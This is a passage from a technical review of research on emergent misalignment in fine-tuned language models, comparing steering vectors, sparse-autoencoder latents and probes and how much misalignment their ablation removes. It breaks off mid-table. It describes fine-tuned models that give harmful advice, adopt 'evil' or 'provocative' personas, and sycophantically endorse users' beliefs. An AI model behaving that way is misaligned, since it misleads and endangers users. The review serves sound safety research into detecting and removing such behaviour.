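Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no single direction deserves to be called the direction for a trait, because many different ones have the same effect. For small steering strengths, steering along v changes the model's output scores (one for each possible next token) by an amount roughly proportional to Jv. Here J is a matrix of how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If there is a vector u with Ju = 0, then

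J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

so v + u steers the model exactly as v does. Any multiple of u would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

Two methods could find directions that have the same effect when used for steering, even though their cosine similarity is zero. Suppose activations have two entries and only the first affects the output. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but steering with either has the same effect because their first entries match. Their second entries still matter for ablation. Ablating (1, 1) from an activation of (4, 4) leaves (0, 0), while ablating (1, −1) leaves it unchanged.

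The argument requires u to be inert for every prompt, but J changes with the prompt. A direction that has no effect on one answer may affect another, so far fewer vectors may be inert for every prompt than for any single one. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that inert directions fill 86% to 94% of the activation space in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on J, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the two agree. Two hundred prompts also cannot reveal more than 200 directions of variation, even if the model uses more.

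In one experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two ways of finding a direction for five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness. One is the mean difference between contrasting prompts, and the other is the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. They steered with each vector, scored the text with classifiers, and measured the gap between the two sets of scores in standard deviations (Cohen's d). They treat gaps below 0.2 as negligible. The largest gap was about 0.25, and the pair with a cosine of −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, had a gap of 0.19.

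It would be odd for that pair to have the same strong effect. When the vectors are scaled to equal length, the principal component is −0.54 times the mean difference plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector of the same length. If effects add up linearly, as the argument about J assumes, the perpendicular vector would have to raise sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly as the mean difference does for the two effects to match. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The reported gaps compare two steered conditions, so two vectors that did almost nothing would pass the test. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and reversing it would turn −0.54 into 0.54.

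Their other main test is easy to pass too. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and found that the classifier scores hardly changed, with average gaps of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the sum still contains all of v, and random directions rarely affect a particular trait much. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the gap reached about 0.7 on one set of prompts, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to higher classifier variance. But the gap is measured as Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

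The model's output scores are harder to reconcile with the argument. When the added vector was as long as v, it moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as steering with v did, whereas an inert vector would have left them unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores even further, but replacement also removes the effect of v. If all these vectors had equally large and unrelated effects, the added vector would move the scores 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as the replacement. In Qwen the ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, as one would expect if the perpendicular directions were not inert at all.

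*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives better evidence that different directions can have similar effects. It studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In three models, vectors found by numerical optimisation had cosines between −0.04 and 0.04 with mean-difference vectors, but had comparable effects on behaviour. Two versions of the mean difference, one labelled contrastive and the other synthetic, were similar only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, where their cosine was 0.80. It was 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen3.5-9B. How researchers construct the contrast may therefore matter more than whether they average the activations or train a classifier on them.

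So steering results alone do not identify a unique direction. But they rule out many, since random directions of the same length usually produce far less misalignment than persona directions do.

### Different directions for different training data

Methods could also disagree because there are several misalignment directions to find. The evidence for several directions is preliminary and comes from one author. In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter extracted steering vectors from six misaligned fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they formed three clusters.

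| Training data | Cosine within the cluster |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, from two separate groups | 0.853 |
| Risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice | 0.746 |
| Profanity and malicious answers | 0.412 |

The medical vector had a cosine of −0.235 with the profanity vector and −0.081 with the malicious vector. Hunter concludes that the clusters are independent mechanisms with no common core.

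Independent mechanisms should have cosines near zero, though, and in 4,096 dimensions −0.235 is about 15 standard deviations below zero. Something seems to push the two vectors in opposite directions, plausibly tone, since bad medical advice can be polite. The steering results do not fit independence well either. By Hunter's measure, the profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the models trained on bad advice, although the advice vectors were only 12% to 15% effective the other way round.

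The design leaves other explanations open. Hunter trained both models in the third cluster but none in the other two, so differences in training procedure, rather than mechanism, could explain why the clusters differ. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and the cosines are harder to interpret because these layers varied slightly. Every condition except the medical one rests on a single training run. When a reader of Hunter's earlier note, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, objected that runs with different random seeds can vary a lot, Hunter pointed to the close match between the two medical models. This reasonably answers the objection for medical advice, but not for the other clusters.

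Nadaf's before-and-after changes and Weckauff and colleagues' probes both suggest that fine-tunes have more in common than this. The number of directions may depend on the model, the training data, or which averages researchers subtract. If there are several, a persona vector and an SAE latent could each capture a real cause of misalignment and still be nearly perpendicular.

### What would settle the question

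Researchers could test whether the methods agree by applying all three to one misaligned fine-tune, at the same layer and on the same tokens. Each method can return several directions, so the overlap between subspaces is a better measure than the cosine similarity between two directions. One subspace would come from the latents that steer misalignment, another from mean differences on several topics, and a third from probes trained on the same topics.

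The overlaps would need to be compared with a realistic null. In one of Nadaf's measurements, a random direction of equal length scored orders of magnitude lower than any direction derived from real text, so scoring higher than a random direction shows little. A stricter null would apply the same methods to an unrelated contrast, such as formal against casual writing. If the misalignment latents overlapped with a formality vector as much as with the "evil" vector, the agreement would not be specific to misalignment.

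Researchers would also need to know how consistent each method's own results are. SAEs trained with different random seeds share only some of their latents, and two halves of the same set of responses give slightly different mean differences. If the directions from the two halves had an overlap of only 0.7, an overlap of 0.65 with another method's direction would be close to the best possible.

The methods could still agree despite a low cosine if parts of the vectors are inert, which is a reason to add a steering test. Researchers could split the persona vector into the part within the latents' span and the remainder, then steer with each part without rescaling either. The methods would have found the same effective direction if the part within the span produced nearly all the misalignment, and different ones if the remainder produced most of it. With latent 14016 alone, the part within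 the span would have 17% of the persona vector's length, so it would have to be nearly six times as potent per unit of length as the remainder to account for half the effect.

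## Whether the measured share depends on how the direction was found

Two directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and very different causal shares, depending on how much the model uses the part of the activations that each ablation removes. An invented two-dimensional example shows how an SAE, a mean difference and a probe could give three different shares for the same fine-tune.

### One fine-tune, three shares

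Suppose activations have two coordinates and average (0, 0) in the original model. Fine-tuning on bad data moves the average to (2, 1). Activations vary around their average with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Only the first coordinate affects behaviour, so fine-tuning changes behaviour only by raising that coordinate's average from 0 to 2.

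The mean difference between the fine-tune and the original model is (2, 1). Ablating that direction returns the average to (0, 0) and removes 100% of the effect.

An SAE might have a latent with the unit decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The shift's component along this vector is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate falls from 2 to 0.8, so ablating the latent removes 60% of the effect.

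A well-fitted probe divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of that coordinate, which gives (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1), or (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1. The shift has a component of about 1.789 along this direction. Ablation subtracts (0.8, 1.6) from the shift and leaves (1.2, −0.6), so it removes 40% of the effect.

| Direction | Cosine with the shift | Shift left after ablation | Effect removed |
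|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | (0, 0) | 100% |
| SAE latent | 0.89 | (0.8, −0.6) | 60% |
| Probe | 0.80 | (1.2, −0.6) | 40% |

The ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If the two variances were swapped, the probe would point along (2, 0.25) and remove about 105% of the effect. A latent at (1, 0) would remove exactly 100%. The mean difference does so well here only because the example subtracts the original model's average from the fine-tune's. A persona vector comes from giving the original model contrasting instructions, so it might not match the shift. If it pointed along (1, 1), ablating it would remove 75%.

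Causal share is based on the number of misaligned answers, so the differences are harder to predict. Suppose the model gives misaligned answers only when the first coordinate is above 1, and that the coordinate always equals its average. Ablating the latent removes 60% of the coordinate, leaving 0.8, which stops all the misaligned answers and gives a causal share of 100%. Ablating the probe removes 40%, leaving 1.2, which stops none of them and gives a causal share of 0%.

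### Choosing latents by attribution

Even a single SAE gives different directions depending on how researchers rank its latents. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared two ranking methods. One used the difference in a latent's activation between a misaligned and an aligned model, much as Wang and colleagues had done. The other used attribution, an estimate of how much a latent contributed to a particular answer.

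Attribution starts from an imagined ablation. Take one token of a prompt, with activation h, and one answer to that prompt. The loss L is high when the model considers the answer improbable. Now replace the activation's component along a latent's decoder vector, h·dᵢ, with the average of that component over a large set of prompts, h̄·dᵢ. The loss changes by

ΔL = L(component h̄·dᵢ) − L(component h·dᵢ)

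If the loss rises, the latent was making the answer more probable. Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each latent, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have about two million. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of h. Along dᵢ that rate is g·dᵢ, and the replacement changes the component by h̄·dᵢ − h·dᵢ. Multiplying the two gives

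ΔL ≈ −(g·dᵢ)((h − h̄)·dᵢ)

The right-hand side is the latent's attribution. They average it over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the attribution for an aligned answer to the same prompt, and average the result over many such pairs of answers.

Suppose a latent's component is 5 on some token and 1 on average. If g·dᵢ is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one, the attributions are 0.8 and −0.4, a difference of 1.2. If the component were at its average of 1, both attributions would be zero, even if the latent could push the model strongly towards the misaligned answer. Attribution therefore favours latents that contributed to an answer, while the gradient alone also picks out latents that could have contributed but didn't.

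This closely approximates the fixed-answer test needed to support claims about a particular answer. It assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two values of the component, so it can be badly wrong where the loss is flat at the actual value but steep further along. The two answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical for both. The ranking reflects what was active before the answer began, whereas a persona vector usually averages activations over the answer itself.

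For the first test, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompt and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. They also kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation between this model and an aligned one. They then tested each latent from the two lists by steering the misaligned model away from it and the aligned model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

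More of the latents ranked by attribution could steer the models, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. The same happened in a test of 148 pairs of answers for a second behaviour, in which a model endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

One latent had the largest difference in attribution for both behaviours. Steering with it also had a stronger effect than steering with any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It is most active on long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, and its decoder vector is close to the output vectors for words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. It is quite different from the toxic persona latent that ranked first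 in Wang and colleagues' list of ten latents in GPT-4o, although the fine-tuned models also differed.

As Dupre la Tour and Mossing say, the advantage of attribution is unsurprising because attribution, unlike a difference in activation, estimates a causal effect. They expect the gap to grow after broader fine-tuning, which would change many latents unrelated to the misbehaviour. But they tested the latents by steering rather than by ablation, so the results do not give causal shares. The results do show that a statement about the "top" misalignment latents in an SAE is incomplete without the ranking rule.

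Searching through many latents can also inflate the measured share of the one that scores highest. If 100 latents each had a true causal share of 30%, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 8 percentage points (roughly what 240 answers per rate would give), the highest measurement would typically be about 50%. A mean difference doesn't have this problem if researchers test only one, but it does if they try every layer and report the best. Measuring the chosen direction again on new questions removes the inflation.

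### Removing ten latents at one layer

Arditi and Chen ablated ten chosen SAE latents together in misaligned fine-tunes, setting their contribution to zero at layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. The misalignment rate fell significantly in both models and the answers remained coherent, but some misalignment persisted. Arditi and Chen conclude that the latents do not fully explain the misalignment.

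Each latent accounts for at most 2% of the squared length of δ, the average change that fine-tuning made at the start of an answer. If the ten were perpendicular, they would together account for at most 20%. Yet removing them clearly changed behaviour, which suggests that much of what fine-tuning changed is unnecessary for the misaligned answers. Ablating δ in the same models would have been a useful comparison. If that had lowered the rate of misaligned answers no further than removing the ten latents did, the latents would contain most of what matters in δ for those answers.

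The reduction is for all ten latents together and cannot be divided among them. Arditi and Chen also chose the latents partly for their steering effects on multiple-choice questions about misaligned behaviour. This makes the set a good test of whether an SAE contains causes of misalignment, but a poor guide to the share that ten latents chosen by activation alone would have.

### A model's own direction and a borrowed one

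Drake and Eberstadt provide the clearest evidence that the source of a direction matters. They applied the same ablation to one misaligned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, using directions from two fine-tunes. They found the model's own direction by contrasting answers in a band of late layers and checked the estimate on held-out answers.

Ablating this direction lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, without making the answers less coherent. With a random direction, the rate stayed near 22%. Each condition had 800 answers. The same model fine-tuned on good medical advice gave 1% misaligned answers, and with that as the baseline the causal share is

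(21.4 − 9.8) / (21.4 − 1.0) = 57%

With a baseline of zero it is 54%. Sampling error alone puts the second figure between about 41% and 64%.

Drake and Eberstadt then took the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code and ablated it from the medical model. This did not remove the medical model's misalignment. Both directions came from averaging misaligned and aligned answers, and both were ablated from the same model, so a causal share of more than half depended on which fine-tune the answers came from.

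This test is also a better control than ablating a random direction, which removes almost none of a real activation. The insecure-code direction comes from real differences between misaligned and aligned text, and removing it still left the medical model misaligned. The fall to 9.8% is therefore hard to explain as the effect of removing any direction the model uses.

The geometry helps explain the failure. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Before taking cosines, they whitened the activations, rescaling them so they vary equally in every direction. This removes the overlap that any two vectors from real activations are likely to have. The financial and sports directions had an ordinary cosine of 0.57 but a whitened cosine of 0.04. The code and medical directions had the highest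 whitened cosine, 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12.

The directions came from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers each, but directions from two halves of the same answers agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.98, so noise in the averages does not explain these low figures. Fine-tuning again on insecure code with a different random seed changed the direction more, giving cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Runs on different kinds of bad data differed much more than runs on the same data.

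Ablation takes place in the unscaled activations, so the ordinary cosine is the one that predicts what it removes. With a cosine of 0.57, ablating one direction removes only about a third of an activation that lies along the other. Ablating a borrowed direction can therefore leave most of the right direction in place, even when the two clearly overlap.

One confound is that the insecure-code direction came from a model trained with LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights, while the medical model had all its weights updated. Drake and Eberstadt argue that this does not explain the differences between directions, because the most similar pair, code and medical, comes from different training methods, while the financial and sports directions come from the same method and have almost nothing in common after whitening. This argument is reasonable for the geometry, but it is not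 a test of the ablation itself. Borrowing a direction from the financial or sports model would have been cleaner.

The result is also consistent with other attempts to move directions between fine-tunes. When Li and colleagues ablated a direction taken from another model, misalignment sometimes increased, and Hunter's vectors from models trained on bad advice had little effect on models trained on profanity. Researchers may have to extract a direction again to measure its share in a new fine-tune, at least when the training data is different.

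Even removing the model's own direction left almost half of the misalignment. This may be partly because this fine-tune depends on more than one direction. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change from medical training, misalignment returned gradually as they restored more, which suggests that many components contribute.

### When removing "evil" makes a model worse

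Ablation can also give a large share with the wrong sign, when removing a direction increases misalignment instead of reducing it. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for a range of personality traits in misaligned fine-tunes, including the Big Five, the "Dark Triad" of antagonistic traits, and "evil". Ablating the "evil" persona vector raised the misalignment rate above 40%, and amplifying it lowered the rate below 3%. A second direction, built to separate socially good from socially bad traits, had similar effects. They describe both directions as guardrails that the model already has.

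A mistaken sign cannot explain the ablation result. The formula h − (h·v)v is the same for v and −v, so ablating "evil" and ablating "good" are the same operation if the two are opposite ends of a line. The model's position on that line matters more. Suppose the original model averages −5 along the "evil" vector, on the good side, and fine-tuning moves it to −3. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is even further towards evil. If amplification means doubling the existing component, it gives −6, which is further towards good than the original model. This would explain both results, even though fine-tuning had moved the model towards evil. If amplification instead means adding a positive multiple of the "evil" vector, this explanation fails, because amplification would move the model towards evil.

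How researchers find the direction affects how likely this problem is. They compute a persona vector by subtracting the model's activations on good answers from its activations on evil ones, so both characters lie along the same direction, and ablating it removes the model's tendency towards either. An SAE can give the two characters separate latents. OpenAI found a toxic persona latent that fine-tuning strengthened and an assistant persona latent that it weakened. Researchers can remove the toxic latent without removing the assistant one.

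The "evil" vector's causal share would be negative. If a fine-tune had a rate of 20% (an invented figure) and its original model a rate of 1%, a rise to 40% after ablation would give a share of −105%. The direction still has something to do with emergent misalignment, since both interventions changed the rate a great deal.

Aneja and colleagues also found that vectors for general traits, extracted from the model before harmful fine-tuning, still regulate behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Drake and Eberstadt, whose transfer failed, ran a different test. They took a vector for one fine-tune's misaligned answers and tried to use it to remove another's. Both results can hold, because a direction can keep its meaning through fine-tuning without being the one that a particular fine-tune relied on.

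### Steering contests outside misalignment

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on more ordinary concepts in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope SAE latents and generated 144 training examples for each, half with the concept and half without. They found directions at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then tested how well each direction detected its concept and how well adding the direction put the concept into the model's answers.

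For steering, a judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero, as when a fluent, relevant answer leaves out the concept. Wu and colleagues used half of the ten instructions for each concept to choose the steering strength and the other half to compute the final score.

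| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as strongly. Choosing SAE latents by their accuracy on labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering. Both results support the argument that the best detector is often not the direction the model uses. The probe may have been at a disadvantage because its stated training objective doesn't penalize large weights, and the birth-year experiments showed how much such a penalty can matter. All the steering scores are low compared with the 0.894 achieved by asking for the concept in the prompt.

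The low scores for SAEs set off an argument about selection. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, point out that researchers usually label a latent by the text that activates it, which says little about what the latent does to the output. They measure the two separately. First they list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector promotes most when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of the listed tokens in the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is approximately

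(1 − r/V) × p

One latent had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" but an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Few latents score high on both measures. High input scores occur mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones.

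Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, dropping every latent with an output score below 0.1. The SAE scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for the SAE, and 0.322 and 0.158 for the mean difference. On these figures, the SAE outperforms the mean difference only after selection.

But much of the gain did not come from the filter. Without it, Arad and colleagues' run of the SAE scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. The filter improved those scores by 86% and 21%, rather than the two or three times that they claim. At layer 31, their unfiltered SAE already scored well above the mean difference in Wu and colleagues' results, so something else about the two set-ups must have differed. Each concept in AxBench also comes from the label of one latent, so filtering out latents appears to drop their concepts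 from the average. A fair comparison would score the mean difference on the same remaining concepts, because those may be easier for every method.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed more of the problem to the labels. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post by topic. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity picked out posts with that tag. After filtering on Arad and colleagues' output score, they kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On AxBench, the SAE came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting.

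This is, as Jørgensen and Hansen say, a partial answer to AxBench. It also gives up one of the SAE's main attractions. The dictionary is still learned from unlabelled text, but choosing a direction from it now requires labelled examples, which could have been used to compute a mean difference directly. The remaining advantage is that the decoder vector was fitted to recurring patterns in the activations rather than to the contrast in one set of examples.

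Other selection rules give different results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next tokens, and in three models this steers better than selection by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best method. Latents close to a probe's direction steer about as well, probably because an SAE often splits one concept between several latents. Whether a latent counts as responsive also depends on the steering strength. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that did not respond even at the highest strength tested ranged from 2.7% to 46%, depending on the layer.

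Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, combines latents into one vector instead of choosing a single winner. The method records how often each latent fires on two sets of text, then looks for a weighted sum of decoder vectors that would make the firing rates on one set resemble those on the other. It measures the gap for each latent by how much a single observation of the latent, firing or silent, reveals about which set the text came from. If p and q are the two firing rates, m is their average and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the gap is

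H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Morise's rule can rank latents differently from a simple difference in firing rates. A latent that fires on 55% of one set and 45% of the other has a gap of about 0.007 bits, while one that fires on 10% and 0% has a gap of about 0.052 bits, over seven times as large, although both differ by 10 percentage points. A rare latent that appears only in misaligned text would therefore count for more under Morise's rule.

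Morise's main test was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask particular kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. At the best steering strength, a judge matched more than 90% of the outputs to the intended kind for four of the seven kinds. The method did better on six of the seven than an earlier way of building steering vectors from SAE latents. Like a persona vector, the resulting vector comes from contrasting two sets of text, so the methods are less distinct than their names suggest.

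These comparisons are only indirect evidence about emergent misalignment, because they add directions for topics, words and types of question, whereas causal share concerns removing a direction for a persona. The output score would also have to change for a persona, because an answer can be manipulative without containing any particular token. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by steering with every candidate latent and grading whole answers. Their search selects latents directly by their effect on output, so Arad and colleagues' criticism of label-based selection does not apply to the ten GPT-4o latents.

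### No common ablation test

None of these studies ablates an SAE latent, a mean difference and a probe in the same misaligned fine-tune. AxBench compares all three, but it adds them rather than ablating them, and it tests unrelated concepts. Arditi and Chen ablate latents, and Drake and Eberstadt ablate mean differences, but their models, questions and judges differ. These results therefore don't show which method finds the direction with the largest causal share.

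It is also unclear how much a figure such as 57% reflects the fine-tune and how much it reflects the choice of direction. A latent or a well-regularised probe might have removed more of the same model's misalignment, or much less. The remaining 43% could come from mechanisms that no single direction captures, or from a slight error in the mean-difference direction.

A direct comparison would have to ablate the same number of dimensions for each method. In the two-dimensional example, ablating any two latents that point along different lines removes the whole effect, whatever the latents represent. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but ten latents still have an advantage over one mean difference. The methods would also need a similar amount of tuning, since searching over 1,000 latents gives far more chances of a good result than computing one mean difference.

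Ablating the directions together would help show whether the methods found the same cause, which their separate shares cannot show. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers 21% of the time. Ablating the mean difference lowers this to 10%, and ablating a set of SAE latents lowers it to 12%. If ablating both also gives 10%, the latents add nothing to the mean difference, and the two methods probably found much the same cause. If ablating both gives 2%, each method found something the other missed.

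## Whether the measured share depends on how the direction is removed or added

Researchers can get a different measured share from the same direction by removing it at more layers, at a different stage, or from the weights instead of the activations. When they steer with the direction, the effect also depends on how much of it they add.

### One layer or every layer

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) removed one direction in three ways. They found it at layer 24 by subtracting the original model's average activation from that of a misaligned fine-tune. Nadaf reports the misalignment rate after each removal, compared with 17% before. The shares below assume that the original model's rate was zero.

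| Where the direction is removed | Misalignment rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, at every layer | 0.25% | (17 − 0.25)/17 = 99% |
| Activations, at layer 24 only | 4% | (17 − 4)/17 = 76% |
| The weight update from fine-tuning | 13% | (17 − 13)/17 = 24% |

The first two rows differ because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. After ablation at layer 24 removes the component, later layers can add it back based on other parts of the activation. Ablation at every layer removes these later contributions too. It also removes whatever lies along the same vector in early layers, where the vector may have little to do with misalignment. The 76% figure therefore covers what passes through layer 24, while the 99% figure covers everything along that vector at any layer.

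Nadaf notes that summaries of this work often give a figure of about 75%, which appears in no version of the paper. The figure may be the single-layer share, rounded and quoted without naming the layer.

Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar gap in a model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction in a band of late layers left 9.8% of answers misaligned, a share of 57%. Ablating it at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, a share of 90% with the same baseline, but also made the answers less coherent. They never count incoherent answers as misaligned but keep them in the denominator, so incoherence lowers the rate. This alone could explain the further fall from 9.8% to 3.1% only if about two-thirds of the coherent answers became incoherent.

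Soligo and colleagues also removed their direction from fine-tunes trained on other data, which eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's borrowed direction had failed a similar test. The results may differ because Soligo and colleagues' models were more alike. All were low-rank fine-tunes of the same original model, and their directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Drake and Eberstadt's two models differed in training method as well as data.

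### During training or while answering

Nadaf tested the timing of removal on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using contrastive teacher forcing to find a four-dimensional persona subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and, throughout training, deleted the part of every activation at those layers that lay in the layer's subspace. Later layers did not receive that part, and the training signal could not pass back through it. Nadaf then tested the model without the deletion, so the result depends only on the trained weights.

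In a second experiment, Nadaf deleted the same subspace from an already misaligned model while it was answering. Causal share measures this second operation.

| When the subspace is removed | No removal | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| While the fine-tuned model answers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

Removing the direction while the model answered questions eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while removing it during training eliminated all of the misalignment. The training result is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. Those models stayed fluent, and their average coherence rose from 86 to 96 out of 100.

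The training result was also similar in several other tests. The rate was zero a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data, it was 0.024% with the projection and 25.3% without it. The rate was also zero when Nadaf trained on dangerous sports advice instead, and when Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with the model's ordinary assistant direction before projecting.

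Nadaf offers two explanations for the gap between 36% and 100%. The finished fine-tune may produce misaligned answers through other routes, or removal at answering time may be a weaker operation. Another test slightly favours the first explanation. Nadaf used a single steering direction to make a model misaligned, then removed the persona subspace while it answered, and none of 2,800 answers was misaligned. Removal at answering time can therefore be completely effective, although a model made misaligned by one direction is an easy case.

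The random control matches only the number of dimensions, and it uses a single random subspace. The three training runs therefore show that training is repeatable, but they don't test whether other random subspaces would be equally harmless.

### The trained behaviour disappeared too

The fine-tuned model gave the bad financial advice it had been trained on in 90.2% of scored answers without the projection, and in none when the projection was applied throughout training. This drop exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Nadaf had set in advance.

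This makes the fall to 0.0% harder to interpret. If the projection prevented the model from learning the bad advice, it had nothing to generalise, and the absence of broad misalignment is less surprising. The subspace might also be necessary for representing any bad character, including one the model is only asked to portray. Nadaf did not test whether the projected model could still portray such a character.

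The same alignment score determines both results, so the disappearance is not fully independent evidence of such damage. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and as the trained bad advice if it scores below 50, so anything that raises alignment scores everywhere lowers both rates. For the same reason, it means little that a model trained on good advice kept its behaviour completely under the projection.

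Other work suggests that preventing broad misalignment doesn't have to eliminate the trained behaviour. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code. The misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. However, the rate fell by only about two-thirds, and learning to write insecure code may depend less on a bad persona than learning to give reckless advice does.

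Nadaf's results also come from one model, at one size, with one fine-tuning method. The split between 36% and 100% could be different elsewhere.

### Activations or weights

The 24% share from Soligo and colleagues' weight edit is much lower than either of their activation shares. The vector that their LoRA update added to the residual stream had a cosine of 0.04 with the misalignment direction, so the direction accounted for less than 0.2% of the vector's squared length. Removing such a small component would be unlikely to stop the behaviour.

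Fine-tuning can still strengthen the misalignment direction indirectly. Suppose the update writes along direction A at layer 10, and the original weights at layer 20 turn A into the misalignment direction, B. The activations at layer 24 then contain B, although the update does not. Removing B from the activations can therefore stop the behaviour even though removing it from the update has no effect.

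During training, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient, which determines how each weight changes at a training step. This prevented the new weights from learning to write directly into the subspace. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal, and the model learned the bad advice about equally well in both runs. These runs trained only two types of weight matrix, whereas the activation experiments trained seven, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

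The opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient that writes into the subspace, lowered the misalignment rate to 11.5% and the rate of trained bad advice from 80.1% to 50.7%. Writing directly into the subspace can evidently produce some misalignment, though training can also produce misalignment without it.

Editing the weights after training did not work either. Nadaf subtracted the persona component from finished weight updates, but it made up only 0.3% of the change, and broad misalignment did not fall. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but misaligned answers became more probable at the same steering strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the removed one.

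The scores for these edits measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than misalignment rates, so they do not give causal shares. But the results do show why a share measured in the activations poorly predicts the effect of editing the weights.

### Why a steering effect is not a share

Nadaf also added a persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning. At each of the three layers, the activation became

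h′ = h + αsv

where v is the first direction of the subspace at that layer and s is the typical length of an activation there. A strength of α = 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The last column below divides the resulting misalignment rate by the fine-tuned model's 27.7%.

| Strength α | Misaligned | Coherent | Rate relative to the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
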